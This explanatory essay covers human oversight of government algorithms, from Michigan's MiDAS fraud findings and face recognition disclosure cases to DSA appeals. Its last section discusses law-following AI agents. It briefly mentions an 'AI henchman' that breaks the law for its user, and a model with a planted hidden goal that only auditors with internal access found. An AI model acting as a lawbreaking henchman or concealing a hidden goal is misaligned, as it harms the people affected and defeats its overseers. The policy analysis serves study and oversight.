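The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human involvement. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, summarised this in *Court ruling on passenger data* as a ban on using black-box machine learning to assign risk values. That may go a little further than the judgment. A model that is trained once and then frozen does not change its own criteria, so a government could argue that it is allowed. But the court's reasoning also relied on opacity. If nobody can tell why the program produced a hit, the reviewer can't verify it and the passenger can't contest it, even if the model is frozen.

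The EU's highest court accepted the automated screening of external travellers because staff were there to catch the software's errors. The digital rights group EDRi, in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, notes that the court cited the European Commission's own figures, in which five out of six people the software picked out were false hits. EDRi thinks this alone should have shown that the system was unsuitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime.

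Both positions are reasonable. An error rate of 83% is terrible for a system that leads to arrests, but more tolerable for one that produces a list for someone to check, if the checking is good. The figure is also some of the best evidence that reviewers don't always defer to the computer, since these reviewers rejected most of what the software flagged. Unlike many reviewers, they had files to check the results against. If a passenger shares a name with a wanted man and the booking contains no date of birth, the software reports a hit, but a reviewer who opens the wanted man's file may find that he is thirty years older than the passenger. Preset criteria, such as paying cash for a ticket, are harder to review because there is no file that could show the passenger had an innocent reason.

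The five in six doesn't tell us how many of the remaining hits were also wrong, or how many dangerous passengers the software missed.

### An application to ETIAS

The EU's planned travel authorisation system, ETIAS, needs human review only where the computer finds a problem. Take a Canadian engineer who has the same name as someone banned from the EU. Under the 2018 regulation and the Commission's published expectations, her application would go like this:

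1. She fills in an online form and pays €20.
2. Software compares her answers with EU, Europol and Interpol databases, a watchlist, and a set of risk indicators. Most applicants produce no hit and should have their authorisation within minutes.
3. She produces a hit, so the application goes to a central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency. Staff there have up to 12 hours to check whether the record really concerns her. If it clearly doesn't, the system issues the authorisation.
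4. If they confirm the hit or still have doubts, a national unit takes over. It can ask for more information, which may stretch the process to 14 days, or call her to an interview, which may take it to 30.
5. If the national unit refuses, it must give its reasons, and she can appeal in the country that refused her, under that country's law.

The national unit's discretion depends on the kind of hit. If the engineer is the person under an entry ban, or her passport is listed as stolen, the unit has to refuse the authorisation. The reviewer can correct a mistaken identity but can't decide that the ban was a mistake. If the hit comes from risk indicators, the regulation forbids the unit to refuse anyone automatically on that basis and requires an individual assessment in every case.

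That assessment could be the hardest part of the official's job. The risk indicators are combinations of characteristics such as age range, nationality, place of residence, education and type of job, which officials derive from figures on overstaying and refusals at the border. An applicant who fits one may have done nothing wrong, so the official starts with a statistical suspicion and has to find evidence specific to this person, for or against. A conscientious reviewer might ask for proof of a job and a return ticket, but a hurried one might decide on the indicator alone and write a reason afterwards.

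None of this has been tried in practice, because ETIAS has not launched. It depends on the EU's new biometric border checks, which have caused long queues and missed flights at some airports, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*. The official website used to list a start in the last quarter of 2026 but now offers only several months' notice, according to The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*. Until the system starts, nobody will know how often the central unit dismisses hits, or how often a national unit lets through someone who matches a risk indicator.

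### Britain's immigration case tool

The UK Home Office uses a system called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which searches the records of people subject to immigration control and recommends which cases staff should take up next, and for what action. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a year of freedom of information requests by the campaign group Privacy International.

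The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled on one of those requests in its *Decision notice* (2024), which includes the Home Office's account of IPIC. The system applies written rules and does not learn from data. It ranks cases by priority, and a member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation. An accepted recommendation has no effect until someone also enters it in the main casework system. There are no targets for acceptances or rejections, and the department says it encourages staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate.

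The software's design makes it easier for officials to accept a recommendation than to reject it. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, they have to write an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. An official with a backlog may want to avoid the extra writing, whatever the guidance encourages.

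A related program, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, helps decide who must wear a GPS ankle tag while on immigration bail. It turns an official's answers into a harm score, which sets a minimum period on the tag. It then recommends whether the person should keep the tag or switch to a handheld tracker that requires fingerprints several times a day. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) reports, citing Home Office replies, that officials carried out 1,768 tagging reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023, about 147 a week, and used the tool in all of them. The group asked the regulator to investigate both tools, arguing that human review may be so superficial in some cases that the decisions are solely automated.

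The regulator accepted in 2024 that IPIC was "not an automated decision-making tool", but that case was about whether the Home Office could keep documents secret. It did not involve observing officials at work or counting their decisions. Parliament has since rewritten the British version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful" human involvement, so the main issue is the quality of the review.

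The obvious evidence would be how often officials reject a recommendation, and no such figure seems to be public. A rejection rate would need careful reading, though. Suppose that a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong:

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations rejected | Sound recommendations rejected | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Reads the files carefully | 80 | 20 | 10% |
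| Rejects one in ten at random | 10 | 90 | 10% |

A rejection rate close to zero would be a bad sign unless the tool was almost perfect. A rate of 10% is hard to interpret, because a careful reviewer and one who rejects cases at random could both produce it. To tell them apart, someone has to decide a sample of accepted and rejected cases again without seeing the recommendation. The Home Office checks random samples of data once a year, but it describes this as a check on each rule or feature, which is different from checking the people who apply it.

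The rejection rate also leaves out everyone the tool did not recommend. Officials review the cases at the top of the list, so if a rule wrongly ranks one group higher, they may never see comparable cases further down. The overall pattern could therefore be unfair even if each acceptance is correct on its own facts.

### How good people are at catching errors

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials may depart from the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also concluded that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools, because a human reviewer reassures the public and gives the agency someone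 to blame. He would require agencies to present evidence that the planned oversight works, and then to obtain public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

Later experiments mostly support his pessimism. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair, and they were equally likely to follow either. Oversight did not prevent the discrimination, and in interviews participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

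*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how workload affects human review, using 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. Some only had to flag errors, while others also had to correct the ones they flagged. The second group put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. The stakes in labelling are far lower than in deportation, but the mechanism is the same as in IPIC, where disagreeing also took more work than agreeing. The study also found that people sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than enthusiasts did, so an agency that recruits reviewers from the team that bought the software may get reviewers who miss more errors.

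Faces are particularly hard to review. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used a system that screens Australian passport applications for fraud. Participants had to pick the right person from the software's list of similar faces or say that the person was absent. They made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Software has improved greatly since then, but that does not necessarily make the reviewer's task easier, because the false candidates a better program returns will tend to look more like the real person.

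### When review works

The main reply to Green is that these results count against badly designed review, not review itself. In the passport study, specially trained facial examiners beat the officers and students by 20 percentage points. The officer in Modesto who rejected around 20% of red-light tickets had a picture, a simple rule and several minutes for each case.

*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence, from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to require cash bail and, in a random half of cases, also saw an algorithm's risk scores and recommendation. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. But the algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge, whether or not the judge had seen its recommendation, so the judge was evidently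 not just copying it. The court was an unusually favourable setting for human review, because the judge was legally trained, had the case papers and had undoubted power to disagree.

The successful reviewers all have information the software did not use, enough time to look at it, and the power to refuse without a penalty. An agency can make each of these a design requirement. It can show reviewers the file first, and the recommendation only after they have recorded a provisional view. It can ask for reasons for both acceptances and rejections, or for neither. For a face match, the reviewer needs information other than the face, such as an address or a date of birth.

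Green's point that agencies usually buy these systems to save staff time is still hard to answer. Suppose a border unit's software flags 600 passengers a day and a proper check takes ten minutes. The unit would need 100 hours of work a day, or about 13 officers on eight-hour shifts. If it has five officers, they have four minutes for each passenger. Most of the 600 will be innocent if the software performs like the systems the Court of Justice considered. The unit can hire more people or narrow its criteria until they produce about 240 hits a day. If it does neither, its officers will have to skip part of the check, and a rule that merely requires human review won't specify which part.

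## Notice, reasons and appeal

When a hurried reviewer approves a wrong result, the person it affects may be the only one left who can catch the mistake. They often have evidence that is missing from the file, such as a letter from a former employer. To use it, they have to learn about the decision, find out what it was based on, and reach somebody who can reverse it.

Someone accused of benefit fraud without any details can only deny it. Having to give reasons also forces an authority to check that it has grounds for the accusation.

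### The test in Mathews v. Eldridge

American courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone by weighing three factors from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976):

1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the current procedure, and how much extra safeguards would help;
3. the government's interest, including what the extra safeguards would cost.

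In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, George Eldridge argued that he should have had a hearing before the government stopped his Social Security disability payments. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because people on welfare may have nothing else to live on. It didn't require one for Eldridge, because disability payments don't depend on being poor and the decision to stop them relied mostly on doctors' reports, which a hearing would do less to clarify. Governments cite *Mathews* to justify offering less procedure, but Eldridge still got notice, the agency's reasons and a chance to answer them in writing before his payments stopped.

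The test can be written roughly as a formula. A safeguard is due if

(reduction in the risk of error) × (harm from an error) > (cost of the safeguard)

Courts don't calculate this, and many of the harms can't be measured in money. But the formula helps show what changes when software makes the decision. Giving each person reasons takes less work, since a program that applies written rules can print the facts it used. The risk of error can become much larger, as it did with food stamps in Colorado.

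### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. For nearly two years it accused people of fraud, mostly without human involvement. The process went like this:

1. MiDAS compared claimants' records with data from employers, state agencies and the federal government, and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account. According to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), it did not tell the claimant why it suspected fraud.
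3. If the claimant did not answer in time, it found fraud by default. Some answers also led to a finding of fraud, as Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) explains.
4. It sent notices that demanded repayment and a penalty.
5. Once the 30 days for an appeal had passed, it could start to intercept the person's tax refunds.

One source of false accusations was income spreading. Employers report wages by the quarter, while people claim benefits by the week. Suppose a man earns $6,500 between January and the middle of February, loses his job, and claims benefits through the end of March. Spread over the quarter's 13 weeks, his wages come to $500 a week, so he seems to have worked every week of his claim. If he truthfully reported no income for those weeks, the program treated that as fraud.

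He could have cleared this up with one payslip if he had known what the problem was, but the questionnaire stated only that "a question of eligibility and/or qualification has been raised on this claim". Many people never saw the questionnaire. Patti Cahoo collected benefits until June 2013, and the agency began to investigate her in May 2014, when she had little reason to expect a message. *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home*, an account by the Michigan AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, reports that most people learned of the accusation when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages.

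In 2021, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan applied the *Mathews* factors to these forms in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. The private interest was enormous for many claimants, who were out of work and faced fines of two to four times the overpayment. The agency gained little or nothing by hiding the grounds for its suspicion. The safeguard would have imposed very little burden, since staff only had to add a basic reason to a standard form.

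Lawson noted that one of the later notices did give adequate reasons for the alleged overpayment, for example that the claimant had quit a named job on a named date. By then the agency had ended the claimant's benefits and imposed the penalty. The fraud notice gave no facts, only the conclusion that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency.

### The error rate

Michigan later checked its own findings more thoroughly than most agencies do. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and that the finding was wrong in 93% of the cases the state had checked by then. The 93% figure, still the most quoted, comes from 20,965 wrong findings among 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

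The full review, which the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes, covered every fraud penalty from the period that nobody had appealed:

| Who decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups together | 62,784 | about 70% |

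The investigators made fewer mistakes than the program, though they may have received different kinds of cases. Nearly half of the findings they helped make were still wrong, which suggests that adding a person is not enough.

In most of the reversed cases, the state still thought it had overpaid the claimant, but the claimant had not intended to cheat. Claimants must repay the money for an honest mistake, but a multiple of it for fraud.

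The comparison in the table also gives a rough idea of how strongly the *Mathews* balance favored using an investigator. Suppose an investigator's time costs $100 a case and a false finding costs the claimant $5,000. If the investigator really lowers the risk of error from 85% to 44%, the expected benefit is about $2,050 a case. Both dollar amounts are invented, but the investigator's time would have to cost more than twenty times as much to outweigh the benefit.

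Stephen Geskey, an agency lawyer, testified that he had advised against the decision trees that produced the fraud findings, and that the agency did not follow his advice. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff reported that the system was finding fraud too often. When the US Department of Labor wrote in September that an automated system may not make such decisions, the agency's director replied that the rules did not prohibit this. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), lawyers who challenged the accusations found that the state could offer no evidence for them.

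### What the courts did about it

The quickest relief came in January 2017, when a federal judge, with both sides' agreement, ordered the state to stop collecting money from the people affected until staff had reviewed each case individually and sent a new notice (Associated Press, 2017). A settlement the following month made the end of automatic fraud decisions binding, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

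Making someone pay for the harm proved much harder. Cahoo and others sued the agency's supervisors and its software contractors. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, let a due process claim go ahead. The supervisors had argued that no earlier case dealt with a computer system like this one. The judges answered that this reasoning would let officials violate the Constitution with impunity simply by adopting new technology.

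Lawson agreed in 2021 that the notices were clearly inadequate, but he did not give the claimants a final win because it was unclear whether the notices had misled each of them. Somebody had opened Cahoo's online account 22 times between the first questionnaire and the finding of fraud. She testified that she might not have read the documents and didn't know whether she had. A record that someone logged in is weak evidence that a person read and understood an accusation.

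In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit ruled for the supervisors after all, because the claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law. The Kentucky detective in *Osorio* has so far failed to use this same rule, known as qualified immunity. The software contractors settled with four claimants for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

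The state courts were more useful. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman, the lead claimant there, that he owed $19,910. He appealed on time through its website. The agency forwarded the appeal to the state's hearing office, which sent it back, and in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund anyway. That September it declared its own findings "null and void", and it later returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people can sue the state for money when it violates their rights under the Michigan constitution and no other adequate remedy exists.

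Three months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The program had stopped more than eight years earlier. About 3,200 people share the money, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024). The agency estimates that around 40,000 people were falsely accused, but Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) explains that the settlement covers only those who lost money without a chance to be heard. Separately, the 2017 review led to refunds of more than $20.8 million.

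Bauserman's case shows that a right to appeal does little good if collection carries on in the meantime. A few conditions in the collection program would have prevented what happened to him:

```
collect only if  the notice gave the facts behind the finding
            and  the claimant received the notice
            and  the time for an appeal has ended
            and  no appeal is pending
```

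The agency can use its own records to determine whether the last two conditions are met. The second is harder to establish, as Cahoo's log shows, but a program can at least be designed not to treat a lack of response as an admission when a letter comes back undelivered. The post office returned the notice of overpayment sent to Michelle Davison, another of the claimants. She later gave the agency a new address because she was working with a homeless shelter.

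### The face search that named Francisco Arteaga

A criminal defendant has far more procedural protections than someone on unemployment benefits, including a lawyer and a trial. But if the police used software to find him, the trial may never examine the step that made him a suspect. The case of Francisco Arteaga, who spent nearly four years in pretrial detention, established a right in New Jersey to some information about that step.

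In November 2019 a man with a handgun robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, of $8,950. Police sent a still from the security footage to a state intelligence centre, which found no match and offered to try again with a better picture. The detectives instead sent the raw footage to the New York police. A detective there picked out a different still, ran a search and proposed Arteaga as a "possible match". The New Jersey police put his photo among five others, and two witnesses separately chose it.

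Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items about the search, from the name of the software to its source code. The prosecution handed over two of them, the matched photo and a list of candidates with their scores. The trial judge refused the rest, reasoning that the software had only supplied a photo and that the witnesses had made the identification.

In June 2023 the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga*. The judges let the witnesses' identifications stand, but held that Arteaga would not get due process without the material he needed to test the software. If the search had picked the wrong man, the real robber's photo was not in the line-up and the witnesses could not have chosen him. The defence could also use the material to show that the police had been careless, or that another candidate on the list was more likely to be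 the robber. The prosecution said that Arteaga should get the material from New York himself. The judges replied that the New York police had joined the prosecution's side by running the search, so the prosecution had to obtain it.

Duke professor Brandon Garrett, who recounts the case, told Duke Law that a false match can do serious harm even if prosecutors never mention it in court. Arteaga's prosecutors planned to rely on the two witnesses and not mention the software.

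The state's highest court narrowed the ruling on 24 June 2026. The defendant in the new case, Tybear Miles, faces a murder charge over a shooting in Jersey City, though no witness has identified him as the gunman. An informant recognised a man in footage from nearby as "Fat Daddy" and gave the police his Instagram name. The police ran the profile picture through a face search, and an officer reported "a positive match" for Miles. Photos of Miles took the top five places in one of two searches, but he came eighth out of ten in the other.

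The trial judge had ordered prosecutors to hand over the same thirteen items as in Arteaga's case. Fasciale (2026), in *State v. Tybear Miles*, writing for a unanimous court, rejected a fixed checklist and divided the material in two:

- Basic information is the minimum that a fair trial requires in most cases. It includes the software's name, maker and version, key performance figures, the database, the operator, the original photo, any edited copies and the photos that matched.
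- Source code and other trade secrets come into play only if the defendant shows a particular need for them. Arteaga had done so with a detailed statement from an expert. Miles's lawyer told the court he didn't know whether the code would help.

This distinction seems sensible. A defendant who learns that he came eighth out of ten can easily explain that to a jury, while few defence lawyers could do much with a face recognition model's source code.

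Miles may still have trouble getting basic information about the search. When prosecutors asked the New Jersey State Police about it, an employee replied that the force had no record of any request in the case. The public defender's office told the court it was "very unclear" where the results had come from. If an audit log had recorded every search under a case number, prosecutors could have found the answer quickly.

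### Appeals against platforms

Large online platforms handle far more appeals than any police force or benefits agency. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) governs these appeals. A breast cancer charity might appeal, for example, when its photo of a self-examination is removed because software classified it as pornography.

Under Article 17, the platform must send the charity a statement of reasons no later than when the restriction starts. The statement has to cover:

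- what the platform did, in which countries and for how long;
- the facts it relied on, and where relevant whether it acted on somebody's complaint;
- whether software found the post or made the decision;
- the law or the clause in its terms that the post broke, and why;
- how to appeal.

Michigan's fraud questionnaire would have failed on almost every line. There are exceptions, notably for deceptive commercial spam in large volumes.

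Article 20 gives the charity at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint contains good enough grounds. Software may remove the photo by itself, but the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. People who reported a post that the platform then left up can use the same procedure. Small companies do not have to offer it.

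If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the charity take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform pays the body's fees and, if the charity wins, must also refund the charity's reasonable expenses. The charity pays at most a nominal fee, and if it loses, it doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless it acted in obvious bad faith. The decision does not bind the platform, which is the procedure's weak point. The charity can also go to court at any stage, though few people would sue over a photo.

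The numbers are very large at the start of this chain and tiny at the end. Platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database* (2025), counted 353 million statements from eight large social media platforms in the database's first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2024), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, studied 156 million early statements and found that in most cases software had both detected the content and made the decision. The share varied widely between platforms, and X reported using no automation. One of the most common grounds was that a post fell outside the "scope of platform service", which would give the charity little help in writing its complaint.

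According to European Commission figures from early 2026, users challenged about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in two years. The platforms reversed almost 50 million of them, or 30%. Article 20 sets no minimum time for reviewing a complaint, but one minute of staff time on each would total 2.75 million hours, or the full-time work of about 800 people over the two years.

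The independent bodies work on a much smaller scale. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

A complaint system can also fail by not letting people make their case. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to an appeal. Meta, which owns both, denied breaking the law. If the Commission is right, the charity could appeal but could not explain that the photo was medical advice, the fact its case depended on.

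### Removal within 48 hours

The American Take It Down Act of 2025 prioritizes fast removal of intimate images published without the consent of the person in them, including fakes made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. A request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the sender believes in good faith that the person in it did not consent. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements on platforms.

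A short deadline makes sense because other users can copy an image within minutes and the harm is nearly impossible to undo. But the Act gives the person who posted the image no notice, reasons or appeal, before or after the removal. It protects a platform from liability for removing a lawful image in good faith, while a platform that wrongly leaves an image up risks a penalty. A cautious company will therefore remove nearly everything people ask it to. Critics such as EFF warned before the vote that people would use false requests to take down lawful posts, and the Act sets no specific penalty for making them.

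American copyright law does better. Under a 1998 statute, a platform that wants full protection from liability must tell users when it removes their posts after a copyright complaint. A user can then send a counter-notice, and the platform normally restores the post after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court. Anyone who knowingly makes a false complaint can be liable for damages.

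Congress could have added notice and a later appeal to the Take It Down Act without delaying any removal. The victim's interest justifies taking the image down before hearing the other side, but it doesn't justify having no hearing at all. Platforms may still offer an appeal voluntarily, and EU law requires them to provide one.

### How many errors appeals correct

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and 2% of the removals are wrong. Of the people wrongly affected, 5% appeal, and 80% of those succeed.

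| | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 20,000 |
| Wrongly affected people who appeal | 1,000 |
| Wrong removals corrected | 800 |
| Wrong removals that remain | 19,200 |

The appeals reviewers do their job well, but 96% of the mistakes remain because only 5% of the wrongly affected people appeal. Raising the success rate of their appeals to 100% would correct only another 200 mistakes, while getting 10% of them to appeal would correct another 800. Clear notices and a simple form therefore matter more here than better reviewers.

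It is tempting to read the share of successful appeals as the platform's error rate. In this example 80% of the appeals succeed, while 2% of the removals were wrong. The gap arises because people who appeal are not a random sample. The success rate also depends on how many people appeal against removals that were correct. Suppose that those appeals all fail:

| Share of correctly affected people who appeal | All appeals | Successful appeals | Reversal rate |
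|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| 0.1% | 1,980 | 800 | 40% |
| 1% | 10,800 | 800 | 7% |

The platform makes the same mistakes in every row. If it made appealing slightly harder, so that only people with a strong case bothered, its reversal rate would rise and it would look worse, whereas encouraging everyone to appeal would lower the rate and make it look better. The 30% reversal rate that the Commission reported could therefore come from either a careful system or a careless one.

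A reversal may also have causes other than a mistake in the original decision. Michigan's agency pointed out that, at hearings, people often present facts it had never seen. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, decided over three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so cases in the user's favor, but many of those were default rulings because the platform had not sent the disputed post. Default rulings are evidence of the platforms' poor cooperation and reveal very little about their moderation.

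The state's auditor found that only 8% of appealed MiDAS fraud findings were upheld, and the Michigan AFL-CIO concluded that the computer had falsely convicted people 92% of the time. That inference was wrong because the appeals alone could not show how often the unappealed findings were mistaken. The conclusion was not far off, though, since the state's own review later reversed 85% of the computer's unappealed findings.

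To measure an error rate, reviewers have to check decisions whether or not anyone complained. For the platform in the example, careful reviewers could check 1,000 removals picked at random. They would find about 20 mistakes and could conclude that the true rate was probably between 1% and 3%.

### Douek's objection to individual appeals

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that regulators pay too much attention to individual appeals. They picture moderation as a series of small court cases, each about one post and open to appeal before a better judge. In her view, the most important decisions come earlier, when a company chooses what its software should detect, how high a confidence score triggers removal, and which languages get enough moderators. An appeal about one post can't address these decisions. People who appeal are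 also unlikely to be typical of those affected, so a company that learns only from appeals will learn mainly about the users who complain most. She would prefer that regulators require companies to disclose their plans and aggregate error rates, and open both to outside scrutiny.

The arithmetic supports her argument. If the platform in the example adjusted its software so that 1.9% of removals were wrong instead of 2%, it would spare 1,000 people, more than its appeals system helps. The adjustment might also let more harmful posts through, and an appeal about a single post is a poor way to decide that trade-off.

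But the charity whose photo disappeared gets nothing from a lower error rate next year. An independent audit might show that the software confuses medical images with pornography, but the photo would still be gone. Someone who has lost an account they depend on for income has an even stronger claim to a decision about their own case. Due process protects people from being treated as an acceptable error in a system that works well on average. Appeals also turn up mistakes auditors didn't think to look for, since a user knows what a photo was for.

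A successful appeal could correct many more mistakes than it usually does. When a reviewer restores the charity's photo, the platform could search for other posts removed under the same rule, check a sample, and restore the rest if many of the sampled removals look wrong. Those users would get their posts back without having to appeal.

Michigan eventually did something similar when it reviewed every uncontested fraud penalty and reversed about 44,000 findings. Appeals had resolved 4,955 cases, so even if all those appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected only about a tenth of the errors. The agency finished the review two years after switching the program off, and by then many of the people who got refunds had gone years without the money.

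## AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

Some unlawful acts never need to be corrected on appeal, because the people ordered to carry them out refuse. In 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Staff and members of parliament barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers did not fire. When an opposition spokeswoman grabbed one soldier's rifle, he pulled it back and pointed it at her. She asked whether he was ashamed, and he backed down.

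*The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) uses this episode to argue that automated enforcement makes authoritarian rule easier. A soldier or police officer can hesitate, refuse or tell a journalist, but obedient software does none of these. A commander who wants to use the police unlawfully also has to get many officers to go along, but would need far fewer with a largely automated force.

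Suppose an unlawful operation needs 50 officers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 comply is about 8%. If software cuts the number of officers to ten, the chance rises to 60%, and with one officer it is 95%. Real officers influence one another, so the figure for 50 is probably too low, but needing fewer officers still makes it more likely that all of them comply.

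Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard. Police officers have used license plate readers to follow their exes, and a Brooklyn prosecutor forged judges' signatures. Small abuses like these need only one willing person, so software that refused unlawful requests might prevent some of them.

### The proposal

*Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, sets out the main plan for building refusal into software. An AI agent is software that carries out tasks with many steps by using tools such as a browser or a database. The article's writers want agents in high-stakes roles to refuse illegal orders, and to refuse illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. They call such agents law-following AI, and they call the alternative an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever this serves its user and the risk of getting caught is low enough. They expect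 agents to read the law as text, look up changes and reason about how it applies, rather than rely on programmers to translate each statute into code.

They don't ask agents to obey every law, and they leave open exactly which laws to include. The core of criminal law, constitutional law and the basic law on injuring others matter most, while jaywalking matters much less. Many crimes also depend on what a person intended or knew, which is hard to establish for software. Their suggestions include inferring intent from the agent's instructions and written reasoning, or ignoring intent and asking only whether the agent did the forbidden thing. This is less of a problem for warrants, because a search that lacks a required warrant is generally unlawful whatever the searcher intended.

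O'Keefe and colleagues would let agents take some legal risk, because an agent that refused whenever it could not rule out illegality would be useless. In doubtful cases, an agent might predict how a court would rule, without counting on a bribed judge, hidden evidence or a pardon. In the hardest cases, it would ask a human lawyer. Predicting rulings works poorly for rules that bind the government but rarely reach court.

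Software should probably accept a lower risk of acting unlawfully than a person does. An officer who makes 20 searches a year, each with a 5% chance of being unlawful, makes about one unlawful search a year. An agent that accepts the same risk on 10,000 searches a day makes about 500 unlawful ones a day. If all 10,000 depend on the same doubtful reading of a statute, they are either all lawful or all unlawful. An agency could reduce this risk by having a lawyer answer each recurring legal question before the agent acts on it.

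### Why government agents would face stricter rules

When a company's agent breaks the law, the victim can often sue the company. Suing the government is harder because officials have immunities, and states often pay the damages for them. *Law-Following AI* gives the example of a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine. Losing the medicine permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. He can sue the warden in federal court, but the state will probably pay the damages.

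Suppose an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing. The prisoner cannot sue the agent under the federal statute because it is not a "person". The staff who withheld the medicine did not know that the note was false, and the state is immune in this example. A court might hold the officials who deployed the agent responsible, but the prisoner would have to win that argument first. The agent also does not fear prison or losing its job, so its design is the main restraint.

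O'Keefe and colleagues would require agents in roles like this to reach a minimum score on a test before deployment. They also suggest that Congress could make any official act void if it came from an agent that had not passed. The second rule could be quite effective, because the person affected could rely on it in court without proving what went wrong inside the software.

An agency that wants an obedient agent is a poor choice to test whether the agent will refuse unlawful orders. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that the American institutions now able to evaluate the most advanced models all belong to the executive branch, which also buys the models and regulates their makers. The think tank proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps inside the Government Accountability Office. The evaluator would need deep access to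 the models. When researchers planted a hidden goal in a model, only auditors who could examine its internal parameters and training data found the goal, and a team that could only ask the model questions failed to find it.

### A search without a warrant

Suppose a detective tells a police department's agent to get a week of location data for a particular phone from the company that stores it. Since *Chatrie*, this is a search, which ordinarily requires a warrant. A law-following agent could deal with the order like this:

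1. Check: the agent looks in the case file for a warrant that covers this phone and these dates, and finds none.
2. Refusal: it tells the detective that it has not run the search, which requirement is missing and how to meet it. It also doesn't try to get the data by another unlawful route, such as a favour from an agency that already has access.
3. Question to a lawyer: the detective replies that a child is missing and there is no time to get a warrant. American law has an exception for emergencies, but the agent cannot tell whether this is one. It sends the detective's account to a prosecutor on call, who decides and whose name goes on the record.
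4. Report: the agent writes the order, its refusal and the prosecutor's answer to an audit log that someone outside the detective's unit reads.

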